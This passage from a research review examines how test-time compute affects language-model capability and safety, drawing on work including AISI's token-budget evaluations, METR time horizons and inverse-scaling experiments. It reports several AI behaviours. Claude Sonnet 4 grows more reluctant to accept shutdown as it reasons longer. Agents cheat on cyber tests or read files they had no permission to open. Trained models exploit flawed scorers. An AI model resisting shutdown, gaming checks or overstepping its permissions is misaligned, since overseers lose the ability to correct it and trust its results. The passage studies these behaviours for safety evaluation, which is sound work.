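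Their solution is to estimate the best of N from the upper tail of a small sample. They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a normal distribution, an assumption that earlier work supported for several models and reward models. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes m answers to a prompt, for instance 64, and the reward model scores them.
2. The program keeps the top quarter, here 16 answers, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores.
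3. It estimates the expected best of N as that mean plus a multiple of that standard deviation. The multiple is about 2.7 for N = 128 and 3.6 for N = 512.

Training then raises this estimate. Answers below the top quarter get no direct credit. Within the top quarter, credit grows faster than the score, because an unusually high score raises both the mean and the spread of the scores in that group.

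In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with m = 64 and compared it with one trained using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rates each answer against others for the same prompt. The average best-of-128 score rose from 12.1 to 13.7. Training with only 16 answers per prompt still improved the best-of-512 score by 0.9 points.

The single-answer score also rose, from -1.1 to 0.6, slightly more than the score at N = 128 did. The new method is therefore better than plain GRPO overall, and this comparison does not isolate an effect on the upper tail. A normalized version of GRPO is a more informative baseline. The new method beat it by only 0.13 points on single answers but by 0.59 on the best of 128, as expected from a tail objective.

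Training for the best of 512 answers instead of the best of 128 improved the best-of-512 score less, by 0.5 points instead of 1.5. The method estimates the tail from only 16 answers, and a higher target amplifies the error in that estimate. A developer therefore can't simply set the target to the number of samples that customers will use.

The gains also depend on the judge. The same reward model supplied the training signal, selected the best answers and measured the result. By its scores, the new method beat GRPO on 78.4% of prompts at N = 128. When DeepSeek-v4 Pro, a separate AI judge, compared the answers, the win rate was 60.8%. Against normalized GRPO, the win rate under DeepSeek was 54.4%, which is within chance for 250 prompts. Some of the gap between the reward model's and DeepSeek's results may come from noise in DeepSeek's decisions, which pulls any win rate toward 50%. The rest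 may come from training that raised the reward model's scores without improving the answers.

The planned number of samples also affects pre-training. A common rule, from a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds the compute used for repeated sampling to this calculation. A smaller model uses less compute per answer, so a fixed compute budget allows more attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters can produce ten answers with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one.

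With both budgets fixed, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the rule recommends. The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models, then confirmed the prediction by training additional small models. The result also held after supervised fine-tuning. However, every model had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the measure was pass@k, which assumes that the user can always recognize a correct answer.

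Heavily trained small models were also harder to fine-tune. Developers instil much of a model's intended behaviour through fine-tuning, so relying on many samples from such models could make that behaviour harder to instil. This is an inference, because the experiments measured performance on knowledge and reasoning tasks, not alignment.

### Updating the weights on the task at hand

All of these methods set the training objective before anyone uses the model. Test-time training applies an objective during use, by updating the weights on the user's problem. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning and search as two ways to pursue the same target, where fine-tuning uses compute during training and search uses it on every input. Test-time training requires the compute of fine-tuning for a single input.

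Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used it on problems where one excellent solution is enough, such as writing the fastest program for a graphics chip. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and ran 50 rounds of reinforcement learning on each problem. In each round, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions, a program scored them, and the algorithm updated a small set of added weights. The system also stored earlier solutions and used promising ones as starting points. Each run cost about $500.

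Their reason for changing the objective is that a discovery needs only one success. "We do not care about the average performance," they write, because nobody will use the trained model for anything else. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), a successor, writes the objective for a given starting point as

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the model's answers, and β controls how much high rewards count. As β approaches 0 the expression becomes the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. For the earlier pair of models, one scoring a steady 6 and the other usually 5 but sometimes 10, the steady model is ahead at β = 0.1, by 6 to 5.6, and the variable one at β = 1, by 7.8 to 6.

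No single β worked well across tasks, so the system adjusts it for every group of 64 answers. It chooses β so that the weights have a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats, from equal weights. If one answer scores above 63 others that are all tied, it gets about 31% of the total weight, roughly 20 times its equal share. The size of its lead doesn't affect this share, so a brilliant solution and an exploit of the scoring program would get the same weight.

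At the time, the method set records on most of the problems attempted. Its program for the H100 chip ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The method also improved the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Experts or the competition organizers reviewed the solutions.

Repeated updates can also move a model further from its starting point than selection can. The 50 rounds used 25,600 attempts in total. Best-of-25,600 selection has a KL divergence from the original model of at most 9.2 nats, whereas the changes from successive rounds of training accumulate, so the number of attempts doesn't set a fixed limit. A penalty for divergence from the original model restrains this movement.

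An objective that aims for the maximum can also lose variety if it concentrates on an early success. *CURIO* (2026) notes that a strong emphasis on high rewards can reduce exploration of directions that score poorly now but may prove better later. To counter this, it adds a bonus for answers that lead to results the system could not predict.

For alignment, the main change is that users can choose the objective. A developer may train an open model carefully for helpfulness and safety, and a user with a few hundred dollars can then train it further on their own score. If that score has a flaw, training on it changes the model itself, unlike search with a frozen model. AIDE selected SpecBench's lookup table once Codex had written it, but selecting it did not make Codex more likely to write another. Test-time training would make another lookup table more likely with every round. These are inferences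 from the method, and the damage ends with the task if the user discards the updated weights.

Some direct evidence about safety comes from a different kind of test-time training, in which the model gets a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that this training mostly strengthens whatever behaviour is already dominant, whether refusing harmful requests or complying with them. Training on math problems alone left harmful compliance roughly unchanged in small Qwen and Llama models, apart from one large decrease. The outcome therefore still depended largely on the model's earlier training.

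### Helpfulness from the best answer, harm from the worst

The wide spread of Model A's scores helps a user who can choose the best of a hundred answers. If the scores measured safety and every answer had consequences, Model B would be better, because its worst answer in a hundred scores -0.75, compared with -2.51 for A's. The right objective depends on whether someone filters the answers before they have an effect.

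In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use one framework to treat best-of-N for helpfulness and "worst-of-N" for harmlessness. In worst-of-N, an attacker repeats a request N times and uses the most harmful reply. The researchers prove that for any fixed procedure of this kind, a developer can get the best model by transforming the reward and then using ordinary reinforcement learning.

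The transformation depends only on an answer's rank u among the model's answers to the same prompt. For best-of-N, the new reward is e^(10u), so moving an answer from the median to the top adds more than 99% of the available reward, and moving it from the bottom to the median adds less than 1%. For worst-of-N, the new reward is -e^(-10u), so more than 99% of the available reward comes from moving an answer from the bottom to the median.

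In tests with Google's PaLM 2 and N = 4, the best-of-N version improved win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, compared with the best existing method. The worst-of-N version improved them by up to 5% on harmlessness. Balashankar and colleagues used separate reward models and training runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. A deployed assistant has to be both at once, so a developer would need to combine separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

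Objectives for the upper tail also depend heavily on the quality of the reward model. At N = 100, the factor N x^(N-1) gives the top 1% of answers about 63% of the total training weight. Reward models are trained on comparisons of mostly ordinary answers, so their top scores are the least tested, and beyond the hacking threshold those scores are misleading. Training for the best of many could therefore teach a model to produce the answers that a flawed scorer overrates. This is an inference, but the gap between Li and colleagues' reward model and their independent judge is consistent with it. An exact verifier removes the problem to the extent that it checks what the user wants.

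Chow, Li, Ousherovitch and their colleagues measured correct or high-scoring answers in their experiments with upper-tail objectives, so the results don't show whether the added variety also makes rare harmful answers more common. It doesn't necessarily, since a model can vary its approach to a proof without varying its willingness to cause harm. But these objectives don't penalize a terrible answer that the user will never select.

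### The arithmetic of rare failures

The formula for pass@N applies to failures as well as successes. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of failing badly, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is 1 - (1 - 0.000001)^1,000,000, or 63%. In ten million runs, a failure is almost certain. To keep the chance below 1% over a million runs, a developer would need to reduce the rate to one in a hundred million.

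Test-time compute raises the number of runs per task. With 100 parallel attempts per task, a system reaches a million runs after 10,000 tasks instead of a million. This matters most for agents that act on live systems, because even rejected runs can affect those systems.

Ordinary testing can't establish such low rates. A developer who observes no failures in three million test runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from fewer tests.

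Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that different prompts carry very different risks. For each test prompt they measure the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it is far too low to appear in a single answer. When users send n prompts with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the chance of at least one failure is

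1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_n)

A few prompts often account for most of this risk. The researchers found that the probability for the riskiest prompt grows predictably with the number of prompts. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the negative logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant fraction. If the riskiest of 100 prompts triggers the behaviour once in a million answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000, the fraction is two-thirds. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

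In misuse tests at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the forecasts extrapolated from as few as 100 prompts to as many as 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the actual highest risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest test prompts, so an unlucky test set can distort them. They also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. This assumption is harder to satisfy for an agent that works for days, because the agent creates much of its own context through the files it writes and the errors it encounters. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of prompts but did not study longer runs.

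A different approach measures the risk of a single prompt with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. The researchers sample from this version and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

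### Training against the worst outputs

Training on average reward becomes less effective as failures become rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. As training succeeds, the model therefore produces fewer bad answers to learn from. A training run of ten million answers would contain a one-in-a-million failure only about ten times.

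One remedy is to train on conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst fraction of answers, such as the worst 1%. By that measure, model A scores -2.67 and model B scores -0.83. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use this measure in place of average reward in post-training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) sets a stricter condition, comparing the whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model and aiming to make harm above any given level no more likely than it is under that model. Earlier safety training limited average harm, which allows a few disastrous answers if the others are mild enough.

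A model still learns slowly from an objective for the worst answers if it seldom produces them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues therefore train a second model to find bad answers that the main model might give. Their method, RePULSe, raises the main model's average reward in the usual way and also lowers the probability of the answers the second model finds. The second model keeps searching for remaining failures as the main model improves.

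They first tested this on a very small language model that completed one sentence with at most two tokens, which was short enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. Each RePULSe update needed twice as many samples, so the researchers gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

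A harmful run by an agent can involve thousands of steps, each harmless on its own, and is much harder to search for than a swear word. The method also depends on the reward model giving bad outputs low scores. If the reward model overrates a subtle kind of sabotage, training won't teach the second model to find it, and the part of training that raises average reward may make the sabotage more common.

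## Capability measured at different token budgets

Outside researchers can't retrain the strongest models with a different objective, but they can run the same model at several compute budgets and compare its scores. Because the weights stay fixed, any difference comes from test-time compute. Researchers usually set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt at a task.

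### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The broadest study of this kind comes from AISI. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
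- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields
- HealthBench, where a grading model scores medical answers against rubrics that physicians wrote

They added AISI's earlier data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the number of models to 12. One benchmark has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

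Each run had a budget of between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Runs this long exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once, so whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part (compaction). In the five main benchmarks, the model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and in the other half it learned only that the software had saved the answer. Every model made five runs at each task under each condition.

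Under the scoring rule, a run scores zero until its first correct submission and counts as a success at every larger budget. A run that would have succeeded at 12 million tokens therefore counts as a failure at 10 million, so each score is a lower limit on what the model could do with more tokens. But the rule is lenient in that, like pass@N, it requires only one correct answer among several. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

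The table shows how much success rates rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the largest that AISI tested. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
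| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a spread of 11.0 points, almost as large as the gain. Per tenfold increase in token budget, TerminalBench gains nearly as much as FrontierMath. Its total gain looks small only because its typical budget is already close to the cap. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest time limit on the public leaderboard, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. The gain is much larger when measured from a lower starting point. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

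McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had flattened by the end of the tested range, counting it as flat if a tenfold increase in tokens gained less than one point. On TerminalBench all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the capture-the-flag suite all ten were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Results on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On The Last Ones, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because it could not get past the early steps. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

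HealthBench was the exception, with all six models' scores leveling off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and that a model answering a medical question has no code to run.

The stopping rule may also explain the flat HealthBench curve. A separate model ended a run when it judged three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent. This rule ended at least 99.5% of the HealthBench runs, and almost none of them came near 10 million tokens. The flat curve shows that the models stopped producing new answers, not that they worked for 10 million tokens without improving. Without feedback, the same rule ended 92% to 98% of runs on FrontierMath, HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, but only 66% on TerminalBench.

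### Retries, feedback and parallel runs

Repeated submission raised success on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. Feedback made the largest difference on HLE, where retrying added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. Correctness feedback amounts to an exact verifier. A programmer with a good test suite can provide something like it, but a person asking an open question about history or law usually can't, so the 9-point gain is the better guide for such questions.

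McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on HLE and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Work in a persistent environment, such as a codebase, needs a long run before a second attempt is worthwhile.

Some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that the grading model scored too high by chance. An answer counted as a success if the model gave it at least 0.38 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and the model's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the best of ten. An answer that deserves 0.20 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass about 92% of the time if the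 errors were independent. The errors cluster by question, so the actual effect is smaller.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from parallel runs than older models did. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Training objectives for pass@N or best-of-N are less attractive if the best use of a large budget is a single long run. In that case, a developer needs an objective that rewards good decisions across thousands of steps.

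### Time horizons and the token cap

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. They first estimate how long each task takes a skilled human. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. If h is that length, the usual curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

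1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. With h at eight hours and β at 1, the agent has an 80% chance on two-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is two hours.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The measure also averages over very uneven performance. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, the non-profit evaluator that introduced time horizons, reports a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks near that length, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

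METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. AISI instead kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task in its cyber evaluations. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, with this budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The low cap keeps results comparable over time. It also keeps the time horizon measurable, because without it the newest models solved almost every task in the suite.

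A low token cap can considerably understate what models can do. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Such runs are cheap, averaging about $10 each. By July, AISI had estimated that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

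Progress also looks faster at the higher budget. For models released in the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

These estimates use what AISI calls "token-censored" success rates. This appears to be the rule used in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, which counts a run as a failure if it has not succeeded within the budget. The rule affects long tasks most. Across 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens in the shortest successful run rose with the time a human needs, following a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. By that formula, a task that takes a human 60 times as long needs 18 to 60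 times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rougher description, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That implies a much steeper relationship, so until the full analysis appears, the only secure finding is that longer tasks need more tokens.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took experts 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. AISI obtained it with a penalised fit, a statistical method that can return a finite horizon even when a model succeeds at nearly every task. In that case, the result depends partly on the penalty. The finding that horizons rise steeply with token budget doesn't depend on extrapolation, since the model whose horizon rose from 40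 minutes to 4 hours stayed well within the range of the tasks.

Increasing a time horizon by the same factor can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If cyber tasks behave similarly, AISI's gains from larger token budgets fall in the range where increases are harder.

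A horizon curve also can't be used to tell whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a run goes on. Some analysts have inferred that the risk declines, because success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. But suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant rate of 2 per hour. About 48% of runs fail in the first hour and only 20% of the remaining runs fail in the second, because most runs on the harder tasks have already failed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a family of horizon curves fits constant, falling or rising risk equally well.

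Zhao also tested two open reasoning models on tasks with checkable steps. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same first steps, largely because the longer task came with longer lists in the prompt. Accuracy on a short task therefore does not reliably predict accuracy on the first steps of a longer one.

### Why newer models gain more from a larger budget

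AISI's July summary states that newer models gain more from extra computation, and the data support this on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's success rate rose with extra computation once it began solving tasks, then calculated the rank correlation between that slope and the model's release date. The correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper slope and 0 if there is no pattern. It was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. With six models, chance would produce a correlation of 0.60 or higher about 7% of the time.

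Newer models gain more from the high end of the token budget partly because they can solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. An older model with the same budget has already run out of tasks it can solve. The newer models also succeeded more consistently on tasks within their ability. On cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. A steeper curve may therefore just reflect a more capable model, and doesn't prove a separate skill at using computation.

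A more specific reading is that reinforcement learning has taught models to use long runs, by rewarding runs in which they noticed an error, tried another approach and reached the right answer. The best evidence comes from a single training run. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a Stanford lecture by an OpenAI researcher, shows that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length rose together during reinforcement learning. Pre-training can't explain this change, because it had already finished. But the evidence concerns single answers, so we can infer little from it about agents that work through tens of millions of tokens.

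AISI dates the fast trend in its cyber time horizons from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post links this to the growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once that training takes up a sizeable share of total compute. But developers changed much else in the same period, including the software around the models, so the timing is weak evidence for that link.

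Larger training runs, rather than reinforcement learning, may explain why newer models gain more from additional tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that larger models gain more per token on harder and longer tasks. Performance eventually levelled off in every release period in its data, so newer models still show diminishing returns.

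AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before. Two checkpoints of one model usually share their pre-training, so later training is the more likely cause of the improvement, but AISI does not say what Anthropic changed.

The evidence that reinforcement learning helps models gain more from larger token budgets is good for long reasoning within an answer but only suggestive for long agent runs. A developer could test this by saving checkpoints throughout one reinforcement-learning run and measuring each checkpoint's capability at several budgets. If later checkpoints gained more from the same increase in budget, the training objective would be shaping what models do with every extra million tokens, including habits the developer never meant to reward.

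### Curves, fixed budgets and safety thresholds

Safety evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe such as a major cyberattack, typically spend less than $100, while a government could spend $10 million on inference. A capability that costs $1 million to elicit today might cost $100 next year, so expensive tests give early warning of what will soon be cheap. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 ICML talk, Brown therefore proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks, the rules that tie safeguards to measured capabilities, to account for realistic heavy use. A threshold would then have to state a budget, such as "the model can complete this attack for under $10,000," so that someone can check whether the model meets it.

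Projecting performance to much larger token budgets is difficult. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points on its cyber tasks. In its illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a run of 50 million tokens costs $10, a budget of $10 million allows about 20 more doublings, but the success rate would reach 100% after about 13 at that pace. The gains must therefore shrink at some point, and cheap runs don't show where. A model's behaviour is even harder to project. Brown points out that the only sure way to learn what a model does after a month of work is to run it for a month.

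There are also good reasons to fix the budget. A July 2026 note from METR compared the main ways to summarise an agent's ability. If scores level off at a low cost, one score at a fixed budget is a nearly complete summary. A fixed budget can also separate models that would all score close to 100% with a larger one, which is why AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The method fails when scores keep rising at high cost. METR's alternatives for that case include the cost of reaching a set score, the gain from each further increase in spending, and the budget at which people become better value than the agent.

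METR (2026) calls the last of these the expenditure horizon and measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human experts need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR gave several AI agents more than $10,000 each, mostly for experiments on graphics chips, and estimated their expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000.

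The runs also show that a rising curve can reflect chance rather than progress. Each agent's record tracked its best result so far, and training times vary by chance, so the record improved even when the program did not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, so a larger budget helped only some of the models. METR adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on this contest. If they do, some of the apparent skill at using the budget may be knowledge already in the weights.

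METR also cautions that scores measured at several points along one long run may differ from scores from separate runs with different budgets. An agent that expects to have a week may spend the first day planning, while one that has only a day would start work at once. This caution applies to AISI's curves because McFadyen and colleagues measured scores along single long runs. If the models paced themselves, the curves understate what they can do with a small budget and exaggerate the benefit of a large one. METR does not know how large this effect is.

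### What success rates leave out

Every benchmark here needs answers that a program, a grading model or a human can check, so much of the work in which alignment problems would be hard to notice is left out. A success rate also doesn't record how a model succeeded. In separate tests by AISI, models tried to cheat in about 8% to 14% of cyber runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. METR has people review suspicious runs and correct the scores, which makes the success rate more accurate, but the rate still doesn't measure how the model behaved.

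An agent's score can rise with its token budget for reasons that call for opposite responses. With more tokens, one agent may find and fix its own mistakes, another may exploit a flaw in the test, and a third may solve the task properly after reading files it had no permission to open. If the checker accepts all three results, the curves of score against budget look the same.

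## Experiments on behaviour as models reason, search and act for longer

Researchers have to record what an agent does, as well as whether it succeeds, to learn whether a larger budget leads it to fix its mistakes or to exploit the test. The cleanest experiment gives one frozen model the same tasks, instructions and tools at several budgets. Few experiments fully meet that standard. Many change the feedback or the prompt along with the budget, and some only compare runs that happened to differ in length.

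### Requested reasoning and actual reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning is hard to control. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked two Qwen3 models for chains of thought of a given length. Qwen3-8B wrote 433 tokens on average when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024, so quadrupling the request increased the length by only 70%. Accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that an effort setting also changed output only modestly. Its explanation is that the setting caps the length, while reinforcement learning has already taught the model how much to reason about each kind of problem. If behaviour doesn't change with the requested budget, that may be because the amount of reasoning barely changed.

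Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so a plot of behaviour against tokens used mixes the effect of longer reasoning with the effect of difficulty. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, therefore used two designs. In the "controlled" design, they gave most models a token budget in the prompt and told them to use all of it, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort. In the "natural" design, they set no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers compared its shortest answers with its longest.

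Ranking answers within each question controls for differences in difficulty between questions. But a model may still write a long answer because it is already confused. Experimenters set the budget only in the controlled design, and there the wording of the prompt changes along with the budget.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Gema and colleagues built tasks to expose the harm that long reasoning can do. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With long reasoning in the controlled design, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the mathematical distraction and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate on the mathematical version and improved with more reasoning on the code version.

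o3 had a different weakness. Some questions resembled a famous puzzle but asked something trivial, such as how many rooms there are in a description of the birthday paradox that mentions one room. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. Training had taught it a complicated solution, and a familiar wording was enough to prompt that solution.

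In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely removed the problem for most models, so the error could be avoided without changing the weights.

The two designs gave different results on logic puzzles in which a solver matches people to properties from a list of clues. In the natural design, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. In the controlled design, several models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, improved when prompted to reason more. Longer reasoning on these puzzles often accompanied wrong answers, but prompting for more of it did not generally cause them.

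These declines aren't typical of ordinary use. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed with reasoning length. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most two percentage points. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different weaknesses.

### Answers to questions about safety

The same experiments included 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as seeking power or accepting changes to one's objectives. The clearest trends came from the Survival Instinct set, which covers how the model feels about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed between 71% and 72%.

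Gema and colleagues class about 110 of the 135 combinations of model and question set as flat or too noisy to judge, and the remaining trends ran in both directions. They selected Survival Instinct for closer study because its trends were clear, so Claude Sonnet 4's decline is larger than a typical effect. The shortest condition for Claude also turned reasoning off and used a different prompt, which may account for part of the decline.

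Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 usually denied having any wish to continue. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop and then questioned whether the reluctance was real. It is unclear what these answers reveal, because the experiment measures what a model writes about being switched off, and a model that expresses reluctance might still comply. The results give developers a reason to test answers at several reasoning lengths, since a test with only short reasoning would have missed the change in Claude Sonnet 4's answers.

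### Reasoning that makes models safer

Longer reasoning can also help a model follow rules. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's o-series models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. The trained models were better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and refused fewer harmless requests. The method changed both the training objective and the use of reasoning, so the improvement can't be credited to test-time compute alone.

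*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., January 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of compute. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason while attackers tried to manipulate them, without training the models against these attacks. In many cases, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. There were important exceptions, especially where the rules left it unclear whether a request was acceptable. Extra reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity, although it helps a model apply a clear rule.

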